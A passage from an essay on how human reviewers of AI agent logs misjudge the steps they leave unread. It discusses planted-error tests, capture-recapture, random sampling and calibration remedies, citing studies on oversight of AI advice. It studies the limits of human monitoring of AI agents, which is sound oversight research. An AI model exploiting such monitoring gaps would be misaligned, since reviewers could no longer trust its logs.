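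Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, had 51 officers at a European airport rate the realism of 600 X-ray images with inserted threats. The officers judged 34% of the images unrealistic. The figure was 65% for threats inserted among loose items in a tray and 8% for threats inserted in bags. In some unrealistic images, the threat seemed to pass through another object or lay at an odd angle. Others showed a threat where no terrorist would put it, such as a gun on top of a small purse.

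Officers at this airport caught 88% of the inserted threats, and Riz à Porta and colleagues think the rate for real threats is probably lower. If officers caught every unrealistic image, they caught about 82% of the realistic ones, so correcting for the unrealistic images lowers the rate only modestly. The rate for real threats could still be below 82% if terrorists hide things better than the software does. Comparisons between officers are safer, because those who catch more inserted threats also do better on a separate certification test.

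Inserting threats also makes them much more common, which should itself raise the detection rate. The officers don't know which threats are real, so the measured rate may be accurate for real threats while the insertions continue. If a company tests its reviewers with many planted errors for a week and then stops, it can't assume that they will keep catching the same share of errors.

A set of planted errors can also leave out the kinds that reviewers find hardest. Dong and colleagues wanted a fair test, so they excluded errors that an expert could recognize only with knowledge from outside the video, and the 44% doesn't apply to such errors. But one video contained a real error of this kind, which placed DNA copying in the wrong phase of the cell cycle. All 12 experts had accepted the explanation as essentially correct until the AI pointed out the mistake.

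Research on AI reviewers suggests that the severity and type of planted errors also affect the result. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), nearly all the systems caught blatant planted errors more often than subtle ones. For *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026), Litvak planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The AI systems caught between 30 and 71 each and 93 together. The seven that every system missed were all omissions, where Litvak had deleted information instead of inserting a mistake. People may differ from AI systems here, but a test made up only of inserted mistakes would not measure how well a reviewer notices omissions, such as an agent never having touched the refund code.

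If researchers change a number in step 12 of a finished agent log, the later steps will still use the original number, and a reviewer may notice the mismatch, just as an airport officer notices a floating gun. Researchers can avoid this by corrupting a tool's result while the agent is working, as in the calculator and chemistry experiments. The later steps then follow from the error, as they would in a real log.

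### Comparing two reviewers

Two people who review the same work independently can estimate how many errors they both missed, without anyone planting errors or knowing the truth. The method, called capture-recapture, comes from ecology, where biologists catch some animals, mark and release them, and later see what share of a second catch is marked. Webster and Kemp (2012), in *Estimating Omissions from Searches*, trace it to a Danish count of migrating fish in 1896.

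For errors, the derivation takes three lines. Suppose a text contains *e* errors, and two reviewers find each error with probabilities *p* and *q*. On average, the first finds *a* = *pe* errors and the second finds *b* = *qe*. If they work independently, both find *c* = *pqe* of the same errors. Therefore

$$\frac{ab}{c} = \frac{pe \cdot qe}{pqe} = e$$

Suppose the engineer finds 12 errors in a set of logs and a colleague finds 10, six of which she also found. The colleague found half of the engineer's errors, which suggests that he finds half of all errors, so the estimated total is twice his 10, or 20 (12 × 10 / 6). Together they found 12 + 10 − 6 = 16, so about four remain.

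The estimate is rough when the numbers are small. Its standard error here is about 3.7, nearly as large as the number of errors thought to remain. Klazar (2025), in *Cardinalities in proofreading*, proves that the formula is accurate for texts with very many errors, but the guarantee isn't of much use to a reviewer. If each proofreader finds 60% of the errors, it takes about 3,000 errors before the proof guarantees an estimate within 50% of the truth at least 95% of the time. (The formula usually does much better than the proof guarantees.)

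Webster and Kemp found that the usual estimates are often too low, even when the searches are independent. If the two reviewers had considered every possible total equally likely beforehand, their results would imply an average of about 25 errors, with nine still unfound. This average is above 20 because the total could be far higher than 20 but can't be lower than the 16 errors already found. A reviewer with good reason to rule out large totals would get a lower figure.

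A more serious problem arises when both reviewers miss the same hard errors. Suppose the logs also contain five errors in the refund code, which neither reviewer understands. The reviewers still find 12 and ten errors, with six in common, so the estimate is still 20, but the true total is 25 and nine errors remain unfound. More reviewers would help only if at least one of them understood refunds. Comparing the 12 teaching experts' findings could not have revealed the DNA error, because none of them had found it.

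The estimate is also too low when hard errors are merely less likely to be found. El Emam and Laitenberger (1999) simulated such cases in *Evaluating Capture-recapture Models with Two Inspectors*. In one case, each inspector has a 45% chance of finding each of 20 easy defects and a 5% chance of finding each of ten hard ones. On average, the two inspectors together would find about 15 of the 30 defects. The basic formula, applied to the average counts, gives a total of about 22, leaving an estimated seven undiscovered when the true number is 15.

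In tests with real inspection data, *Quantitative evaluation of capture-recapture models to control software inspections* found that no capture-recapture model was accurate enough with fewer than four inspectors, and that the estimates were substantially too low. El Emam and Laitenberger are more positive because they judged the method by whether it led to the right decision, which an inaccurate estimate can still do. In their simulations with two inspectors, Chapman's version, which is adjusted for small samples, led to better decisions about whether to inspect again than the usual practice of never reinspecting.

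In a partial review, the estimate also depends on how the two reviewers choose what to read. If both start at the top of a 40-step log and stop at step 20, their estimate covers only the first 20 steps. If they divide the log between them, they will find no errors in common, and the formula will divide by zero. If each independently reads a random half, every error has the same chance of being found, and the estimate covers the whole log, including steps that neither opened. *A Data Quality Metric (DQM)* (2016) applies a related method from ecology to data sets in which each worker checks only some of the records.

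Like the correction for detection rates, capture-recapture can't help when a check finds no errors. If neither reviewer finds one, the formula gives zero divided by zero, whether the work is flawless or both reviewers missed every error.

### Sampling what nobody read

The most direct way to learn about the unread part is to read a random sample of it. Lawyers do this in document disclosure, where one side in a lawsuit must hand over relevant documents from a large collection. People or software set aside the documents that seem irrelevant, and nobody checks most of them afterwards. In an elusion test, lawyers read a random sample of the set-aside documents and count how many are relevant.

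Suppose lawyers read a random 300 of 10,000 unreviewed documents and find none relevant. By the rule of three, the 95% upper limit on the share that is relevant is 3/300, or 1%, so the 10,000 could still include about 100 relevant documents. Whether that is acceptable depends on how many relevant documents the main review found. If it found 1,000, it probably caught at least 91% of them, but if it found 50, it may have caught as few as a third.

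*The Data Problem in Software Vulnerability Analysis* (2026), a survey of research on software vulnerabilities, estimates how many eligible papers its screening missed. A second reader checked 122 of the 591 excluded papers and found seven that belonged in the survey. After adjusting for how the sample was drawn, the survey estimates that 4.5% of the exclusions were wrong, with a range from 0.7% to 8.4%. That implies about 21 more eligible papers among the 469 that nobody reread, compared with the 1,522 in the survey. The estimate assumes that the second reader made no mistakes.

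Errors in the unexamined part are usually rare, so a sample may contain too few to show where they occur. *Who Is the Regression About?* (2026) gives an example in which an AI labels job postings and misses 55% of the 13% that have a certain feature. A random sample of 250 postings would contain only about 18 of these misses, spread over ten groups the researcher wants to compare. When a log is short, a sample also has to cover a large share of it to be informative. If the engineer checks eight of her 32 unread steps at random and finds no errors, she still can't rule out with 95% confidence that eight of the other 24 are wrong.

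An elusion test measures errors, but it could also measure confidence if the reviewer first stated the probability that the sample will contain no relevant documents. If she believes that 0.1% of the unread documents are relevant, she should give a sample of 300 about a 74% chance of containing none. Over many reviews, comparing her forecasts with the results would show whether she is calibrated about material she hasn't read, without anyone having to read all of it.

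### An experiment that would isolate the effect

If reviewers are overconfident about unread parts, it may be because they trusted the AI too much from the start or skipped the parts they already trusted, rather than because of their partial check. The citation study by Ding and colleagues had the second problem. When people checked random citations, they trusted the answer no more than an answer without citations, but they had chosen which answers to check.

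An experiment could separate these explanations by randomizing what each person reads. Suppose researchers assemble many agent logs of 40 steps. Half of the logs have no faulty steps, and the other half have four in random positions. The researchers tell participants this so that everyone has the same grounds for an initial belief. In each log, they seal 20 random steps, which no participant reads. They then randomly assign each participant to read none, four, eight or 16 of the other steps, also drawn at random.

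All participants state the probability that the 20 sealed steps are all correct, once before reading and once after. The sealed steps are the same for everyone, so the groups differ only in what they read. The group that reads nothing shows how much confidence changes just because people answer twice. The table gives the warranted confidence if the assigned steps contain no errors.

| Steps read | Warranted confidence if the reader notices every error | If she notices half of them |
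|---|---|---|
| 0 | 53% | 53% |
| 4 | 62% | 57% |
| 8 | 72% | 62% |
| 16 | 90% | 72% |

If people who read eight sound steps went from 53% to 85% confidence on average, while those who read nothing stayed at 53%, the check would have raised confidence by 32 points. The justified rise would be 19 points for readers who catch every error and about nine for readers who miss half. To know which figure applies, researchers would have to measure how often participants catch errors, which they could do using the faulty steps that some participants read.

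Comparing the groups would help to identify the mistake. If confidence rose about as much after four steps as after 16, people would be ignoring sample size, as the students with the coins largely did. Researchers could also remind half the participants of the sealed steps just before the second rating. If the reminder lowered confidence, that would suggest people had neglected those steps. The first rating already draws attention to the sealed steps, so some participants should give only the second.

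The analysis should compare groups by what their assigned steps contained, not by what people noticed. Otherwise the group that found no errors would include many careless readers who overlooked one. Another group could read a text of the same length with no information about the agent's accuracy, to test whether the effort of reading alone makes people more confident. The experiment would need about 100 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point difference between two groups, if individual changes in confidence have a standard deviation of 25 points.

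A brief search found no experiment of this kind with AI outputs or logs. The school experiment by Gehlbach and colleagues is similar in that it randomly assigned which arguments people read, but it didn't measure their confidence in the arguments they hadn't seen. Recchia and colleagues let participants choose what to look up about an AI's answer, and measured their confidence before and after this research, but only in the answer as a whole.

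## What makes that confidence more accurate?

Suppose the engineer is 85% confident that her 32 unread steps are all correct, but her check supports only 60% confidence. She can close the gap by lowering her confidence, or by checking more steps or checking them better until the evidence supports 85%. Different remedies for overconfidence therefore aim to change her stated confidence, her detection rate, or her coverage.

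A remedy can improve one of these and still make her calibration worse. If a new display raises her warranted confidence from 60% to 65% but makes her 95% confident, she is reviewing better but is more overconfident. Researchers have tested the remedies below mostly on trivia questions, puzzles and medical cases, and none of these tests measured confidence in the unread part of a log.

### Listing what one doesn't know

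An easy remedy is to ask the reviewer what she doesn't know before she states her confidence. Walters, Fernbach and colleagues (2015) tested this in *Known Unknowns* with general knowledge questions. In their first experiment, 134 students wrote down their reasons for feeling more or less sure of three answers, then rated on a seven-point scale how far each reason concerned something unknown. Overconfidence was nearly four points lower for each step up that scale. But students who already felt unsure may simply have listed more unknowns.

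In a second experiment, the researchers therefore randomly assigned 254 people to groups and had them answer eight questions with four options each. One group listed two missing facts that would help them choose. Another wrote two reasons why an option they had rejected might be right, an older remedy for overconfidence.

| Group | Confidence | Correct answers | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|
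| No prompt | 61.1% | 37.6% | 23.5 points |
| Listed unknowns | 56.8% | 41.3% | 15.5 points |
| Argued for another option | 61.4% | 44.2% | 17.2 points |

People who listed unknowns were eight points less overconfident, but only about half of that difference came from lower confidence. The rest came from getting more answers right, and that improvement in accuracy could be due to chance. Arguing for another option improved accuracy but left confidence unchanged.

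The third experiment gives cleaner evidence. Each of 250 people answered ten questions without a prompt and ten with one. Listing unknowns lowered average confidence from 67.8% to 62.8% while accuracy stayed at about 62%, so overconfidence fell from 5.5 points to 0.8. Arguing for the other option lowered overconfidence only from 4.5 points to 3.4, but the difference between the two prompts could again be due to chance.

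Listing unknowns would harm people who were already well calibrated if it lowered everyone's confidence. Walters and colleagues checked for this by comparing topics. In four topics where people were overconfident, such as the calories in food, listing unknowns cut overconfidence from 15.3 points to 6.8. In five others, where people were calibrated or slightly underconfident, they went from 2.6 points underconfident to 3.9, which is no clear change. The researchers conclude that listing unknowns selectively reduces overconfidence. They may be right, but the difference between the two groups of topics narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.063), and the data would also fit a fall of about six points where people were already calibrated. The study also compared topics rather than people, so it doesn't show what happens to people who are well calibrated in general.

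Before rating the log, the engineer could write down two things she doesn't know about the unread steps that would change her mind, such as whether the agent ever opened the refund code. As Walters and colleagues point out, this works only for gaps that a person knows enough to recognize. Someone who doesn't know that refunds have their own code can't list that question. The engineer could name two unknowns whether she had left 32 steps unread or only three, so the exercise may remind her of the gap, but she can't judge from it how much the gap matters.

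### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

Reviewers can also record their own judgment before they see the AI's. This should raise their detection rate by giving them something to compare the AI's answer with. It is a form of cognitive forcing, which makes people think for themselves before they accept advice. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos applied it to AI advice in 2021.

In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) had 48 physicians classify heart sounds with the help of an AI that became less and less reliable. The physicians' performance fell along with the AI's, even when they had to classify the sounds themselves first.

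*A human in the loop is not a control* (Neely, 2026), a commentary on the trial, reports that physicians' accuracy fell from about 81% to about 58% as the AI's reliability fell in stages from 90% to zero. In the last stage, physicians who had judged first were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for those who saw the AI's answer first. That difference is uncertain because the trial had so few physicians. The AI's failure was also much more abrupt than most failures in practice. Still, the trial does not support the idea that judging first protects people from a failing AI.

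Schlicker and colleagues also found that the physicians' confidence fell faster than their trust in the AI. Some loss of confidence was appropriate, since they were making more mistakes, but some physicians may have blamed themselves before they blamed the AI. According to Neely, only 12.5% said without being asked that the AI had got worse, and 37.5% said so when asked directly.

Judging first didn't prevent overconfidence in the experiment by Recchia and colleagues either. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) found that people who were more confident in their first answer were less likely to switch to an AI answer that contradicted it. Each extra point of confidence on a five-point scale went with 42% lower odds of switching. This reluctance to switch protects correct first answers, but it also makes people less likely to correct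 wrong ones.

Before opening a log, the engineer could list the parts of the program that a correct fix has to change. If her list included the refund code and no step changed it, she could notice an omission that she would miss by reading the steps alone. This seems a more promising use of an early judgment than guessing the AI's answer, though neither experiment tested it.

### Showing how confident the AI is

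If an AI marks which of its answers are doubtful, people can focus their effort on those. Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026), in *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, gave 184 people 20 logic puzzles. Participants answered each puzzle alone, then saw advice from a simulated AI, labeled high, medium or low confidence, and could change their answer. The researchers scripted the advice so that half of it was right. On eight puzzles the label was appropriate, with high confidence in right advice or low confidence in wrong advice. The label was misleading on seven puzzles and medium on the other five.

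The advice raised people's accuracy by 20 percentage points when its confidence label fitted and by only two when the label was misleading. People tended to abandon their own right answers for wrong advice labelled high-confidence, and to reject right advice labelled low-confidence. Fregosi and colleagues call the fitting labels calibrated, but they mostly varied discrimination, since each label indicated whether that particular answer was right. They also used different puzzles for the two kinds of label, in a fixed order, so the puzzles may explain part of the difference.

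People's ratings of the advice were a poor guide to the quality of the labels. On a four-point scale, they rated high-confidence advice as more useful than low-confidence advice (2.48 versus 1.87), but rated advice with fitting labels as only slightly more useful than advice with misleading ones (2.21 versus 2.09).

An AI can instead explain its answer. Cohen and colleagues had 27 people infer the missing panel in visual puzzles, first without help. Seeing the AI's answer then raised their accuracy from 37% to 50% but did not raise their confidence, which went from 3.66 to 3.61 on a five-point scale. Seeing an explanation after that raised their confidence to 3.81 without improving their accuracy, which was 49%.

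In a second experiment, 100 people, in separate groups, tried ten puzzles, six of which the AI answered correctly. Each group received no help, the AI's answer alone, the answer with one of two kinds of explanation, or the answer with the AI's probabilities for each option. The groups with AI help were right 54% to 61% of the time, with no clear difference between them, so they did about as well as if they had accepted every AI answer.

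The results were different for 80 people who answered logic questions from a law school admission test. The AI was again right 60% of the time. People who saw its written explanations were right 72.5% of the time, compared with 48.5% for those who saw only its answers and 47% for those who saw its probabilities. They also corrected more of the AI's wrong answers, though still fewer than half (47.5%, versus 27.5% for those who saw only its answers). One likely reason is that a reader can test a verbal argument line by line, which is harder with a description of a visual pattern. The researchers asked participants how much they trusted the AI but not how sure they were of each answer, so the higher accuracy doesn't show better calibration.

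In a log, confidence labels would mainly affect which steps the engineer reads. Suppose four of the 40 steps are wrong, the agent labels eight as doubtful, and she checks those eight and catches every error in them. If three of the wrong steps are among the eight, one error remains in the other 32. If the labels are no better than random, about three errors remain, and she may trust those 32 steps more because they carry no warning.

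An AI can also withhold an answer when it is unsure, which is called selective prediction. According to *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025), a drawback is that this increases false negatives, cases where people miss something that is there.

### Learning from feedback

People may be able to correct for a badly calibrated AI if they find out often enough when it was wrong. In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) gave 200 people 50 trials each. In each trial, people watched a one-second animation of colored dots, then saw which color an AI said had the most dots and how confident it was. They judged whether the AI was right and were immediately told whether it was. The colors had equal numbers of dots, and the AI's answer was counted as right half the time, so people could succeed only by learning how the AI's confidence related to its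 accuracy.

| AI's stated confidence | Correct judgments, first 10 rounds | Correct judgments, last 10 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62% | 86% |
| Too high | 55% | 87% |
| Too low | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed (higher when the AI was wrong) | 42% | 69% |

People facing the overconfident AI at first accepted 62% of its wrong answers, and by the end only 19%. Li and Steyvers describe the learning with a formula that converts the AI's stated confidence *c* into the probability *v* that a person gives to its being right:

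$$\log\frac{v}{1-v} = b + w\log\frac{c}{1-c}$$

Here *b* is the person's general trust in the AI and *w* is how strongly they respond to its stated confidence. After each round, both change in proportion to how wrong the person's expectation was. At the start, *b* averaged about 0.6, so when the AI claimed to be 50% sure, people thought it was about 65% likely to be right. After 50 rounds with the overconfident AI, *b* had fallen to −1.9, which lowered that 65% to about 13%.

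People given the reversed scale had to learn a negative *w*. In that group, 44% were still right no more than 60% of the time over the last 20 rounds, compared with fewer than 15% in the other groups. It is apparently easier for people to learn that an AI exaggerates its confidence than to learn that higher confidence means it is less likely to be right.

*Doctors vs. Algorithms*, by Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), however, concludes that physicians struggle to learn from evidence that contradicts an AI. In the study, an AI wrongly classified fictitious patients as more or less sensitive to a treatment. Physicians treated the patients and saw results that could have shown them that all the patients were equally sensitive. This feedback may have been harder to use than the feedback in the dot experiment, because one patient's result reveals little about a treatment that works only some of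 the time.

People may learn even less from experience when they don't measure their results. In a trial by METR, described in a newsletter by TinyFish, 16 experienced developers thought AI tools had made them about 20% faster, but the tools had made them 19% slower. METR thinks the slowdown may be specific to those developers and tools, but considers the finding that people misjudge such effects more likely to last.

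The people in the dot experiment got 50 results in about nine minutes. An engineer may wait months to learn that a fix was faulty, and she never hears about errors that nobody notices. Her company could give her faster feedback by planting errors and telling her what share of them she catches. To give her feedback on the steps she didn't read, a colleague could check a random few of them after she has stated her confidence.

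### Getting reviewers to look at more

Drew and Williams (2017) used an eye tracker to show people where they had already looked during visual searches, and found that this feedback didn't help. A list of unopened log steps might not improve a reviewer's search either, but she would no longer have to report her coverage from memory.

Reviewers may also read more if someone holds them responsible. According to the TinyFish newsletter, Le and Kunz found in six experiments that people become complacent about AI mainly because nobody holds them accountable for monitoring it. The newsletter gives no figures, so the size of the effect is unclear. The finding fits Lijo's model, in which reviewers have less reason to check when missed errors harm others instead of them.

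More effort doesn't necessarily produce more accurate confidence. Bonuses for correct answers didn't prevent overconfidence in the experiment by Recchia and colleagues. A manager could instead use the Brier score to hold reviewers accountable for the confidence they state. Suppose the engineer believes that a log is 72% likely to be right. If she says 72%, her expected score is 0.20. If she says 95%, it is 0.25, which is worse. An honest answer always gives her the best expected score. Blaming her for every fault in approved work, by contrast, would encourage her to reject sound work. However, she can't use the score to determine whether her 72% belief is justified.

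Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, propose a broader set of measures. They argue that long use of AI agents erodes the skills and attention that reviewers need, so organizations can't rely on interfaces alone. Among other things, organizations should:

- separate the reviewer from anyone who benefits if the output passes
- drop productivity targets that discourage scrutiny
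- plant known errors, and give reviewers a break, other work or retraining when they miss them
- compare agents' summaries with the raw logs
- watch for reviews that get shorter while the approval rate stays the same

The position paper acknowledges that such monitoring is workplace surveillance and that people may adapt their behavior to whatever the organization tracks. It argues for these measures but doesn't test them. It also recommends that reviewers record their own view first, which didn't help the physicians in the heart-sound trial.

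### Reading at random and reporting coverage

Most of these remedies try to improve the reviewer's judgment of what she hasn't read. If she reads a random sample, she could instead calculate how confident to be about the rest.

1. Before opening the log, she decides how many steps to check. Software draws them at random after the agent has finished.
2. She checks each of those steps against the evidence, such as the changed files.
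3. With her verdict, she reports how many steps she checked, how she chose them and what she found.
4. She calculates her confidence in the other steps from that result, her detection rate and the agent's record.

The table applies this to the 40-step log when she finds no errors, assuming she notices every error in the steps she reads. The two middle columns also assume she initially considered every error rate equally likely.

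| Steps checked | Chance that any one unread step is right | Chance that all unread steps are right | Wrong steps she can't rule out with 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 90% | 22% | 11 |
| 16 | 94% | 41% | 5 |
| 24 | 96% | 61% | 3 |
| 32 | 97% | 80% | 1 |

Suppose tests with planted errors show that a reviewer notices only three-quarters of the errors she reads. If she checks eight steps of a 40-step log and finds no errors, she still can't rule out that 15 of the 40 are wrong. Few companies would keep using an agent that made so many errors, so she should usually start from the agent's record instead of a pessimistic belief. If its earlier logs were fully checked and contained four wrong steps out of 400, and errors are independent, then the eight clean checks raise the chance that the other 32 steps are all correct only from 68.0% to 68.5%. The checks are mainly useful in case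 this log is unlike the earlier ones.

A reviewer could report that she checked eight of 40 steps, chosen at random, against the files and found no errors. She could add that she hasn't read the other 32 and thinks there is about a 68% chance that they are all correct. Her manager can then see how much of that estimate is based on what she read and decide whether a more thorough check is worth the time.

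The calculation doesn't cover steps the agent should have taken but didn't, so she still needs to test the result and compare it with her own list of what the fix required.

Random reading also makes no use of a skilled reviewer's knowledge of where errors lie. Suppose one of the log's 40 steps is faulty, and the engineer considers eight of the steps risky because they edit files or delete data. The table shows her chance of finding the faulty step with eight checks, depending on how good her judgment is.

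| How she uses eight checks | The fault has a 60% chance of being in a risky step | The fault has a 10% chance of being in a risky step |
|---|---|---|
| All eight risky steps | 60% | 10% |
| Eight random steps | 20% | 20% |
| Four random risky steps and four random others | 35% | 16% |

Targeted checks find three times as many faults as random ones if she judges the risks well, but half as many if she judges them badly, and a clean result won't reveal her mistake. The mixture keeps part of the advantage and gives her some evidence about the steps she considered safe. The AI reviewer's lookups in Lijo's experiment suggest that knowing where to look can be valuable. A brief search found no experiment that compared random and targeted checks by people reviewing agent logs.

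If she checks some steps because they are risky and others at random, she has to keep the results separate. Finding no errors in the risky steps is evidence about risky steps, and only the four random checks among the other 32 are a fair sample of those. Even if all four are right, she can't rule out with 95% confidence that half of those 32 steps are wrong. With time for 12 checks, she could read all eight risky steps and four of the others, but her evidence about the others would be just as weak.

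Randomly chosen steps can also be harder to judge. Like METR's investigators, an engineer who opens only step 23 may lack the context to interpret it. She may have to read several steps around each one she draws, which takes time and doesn't increase her coverage unless she checks those steps too.
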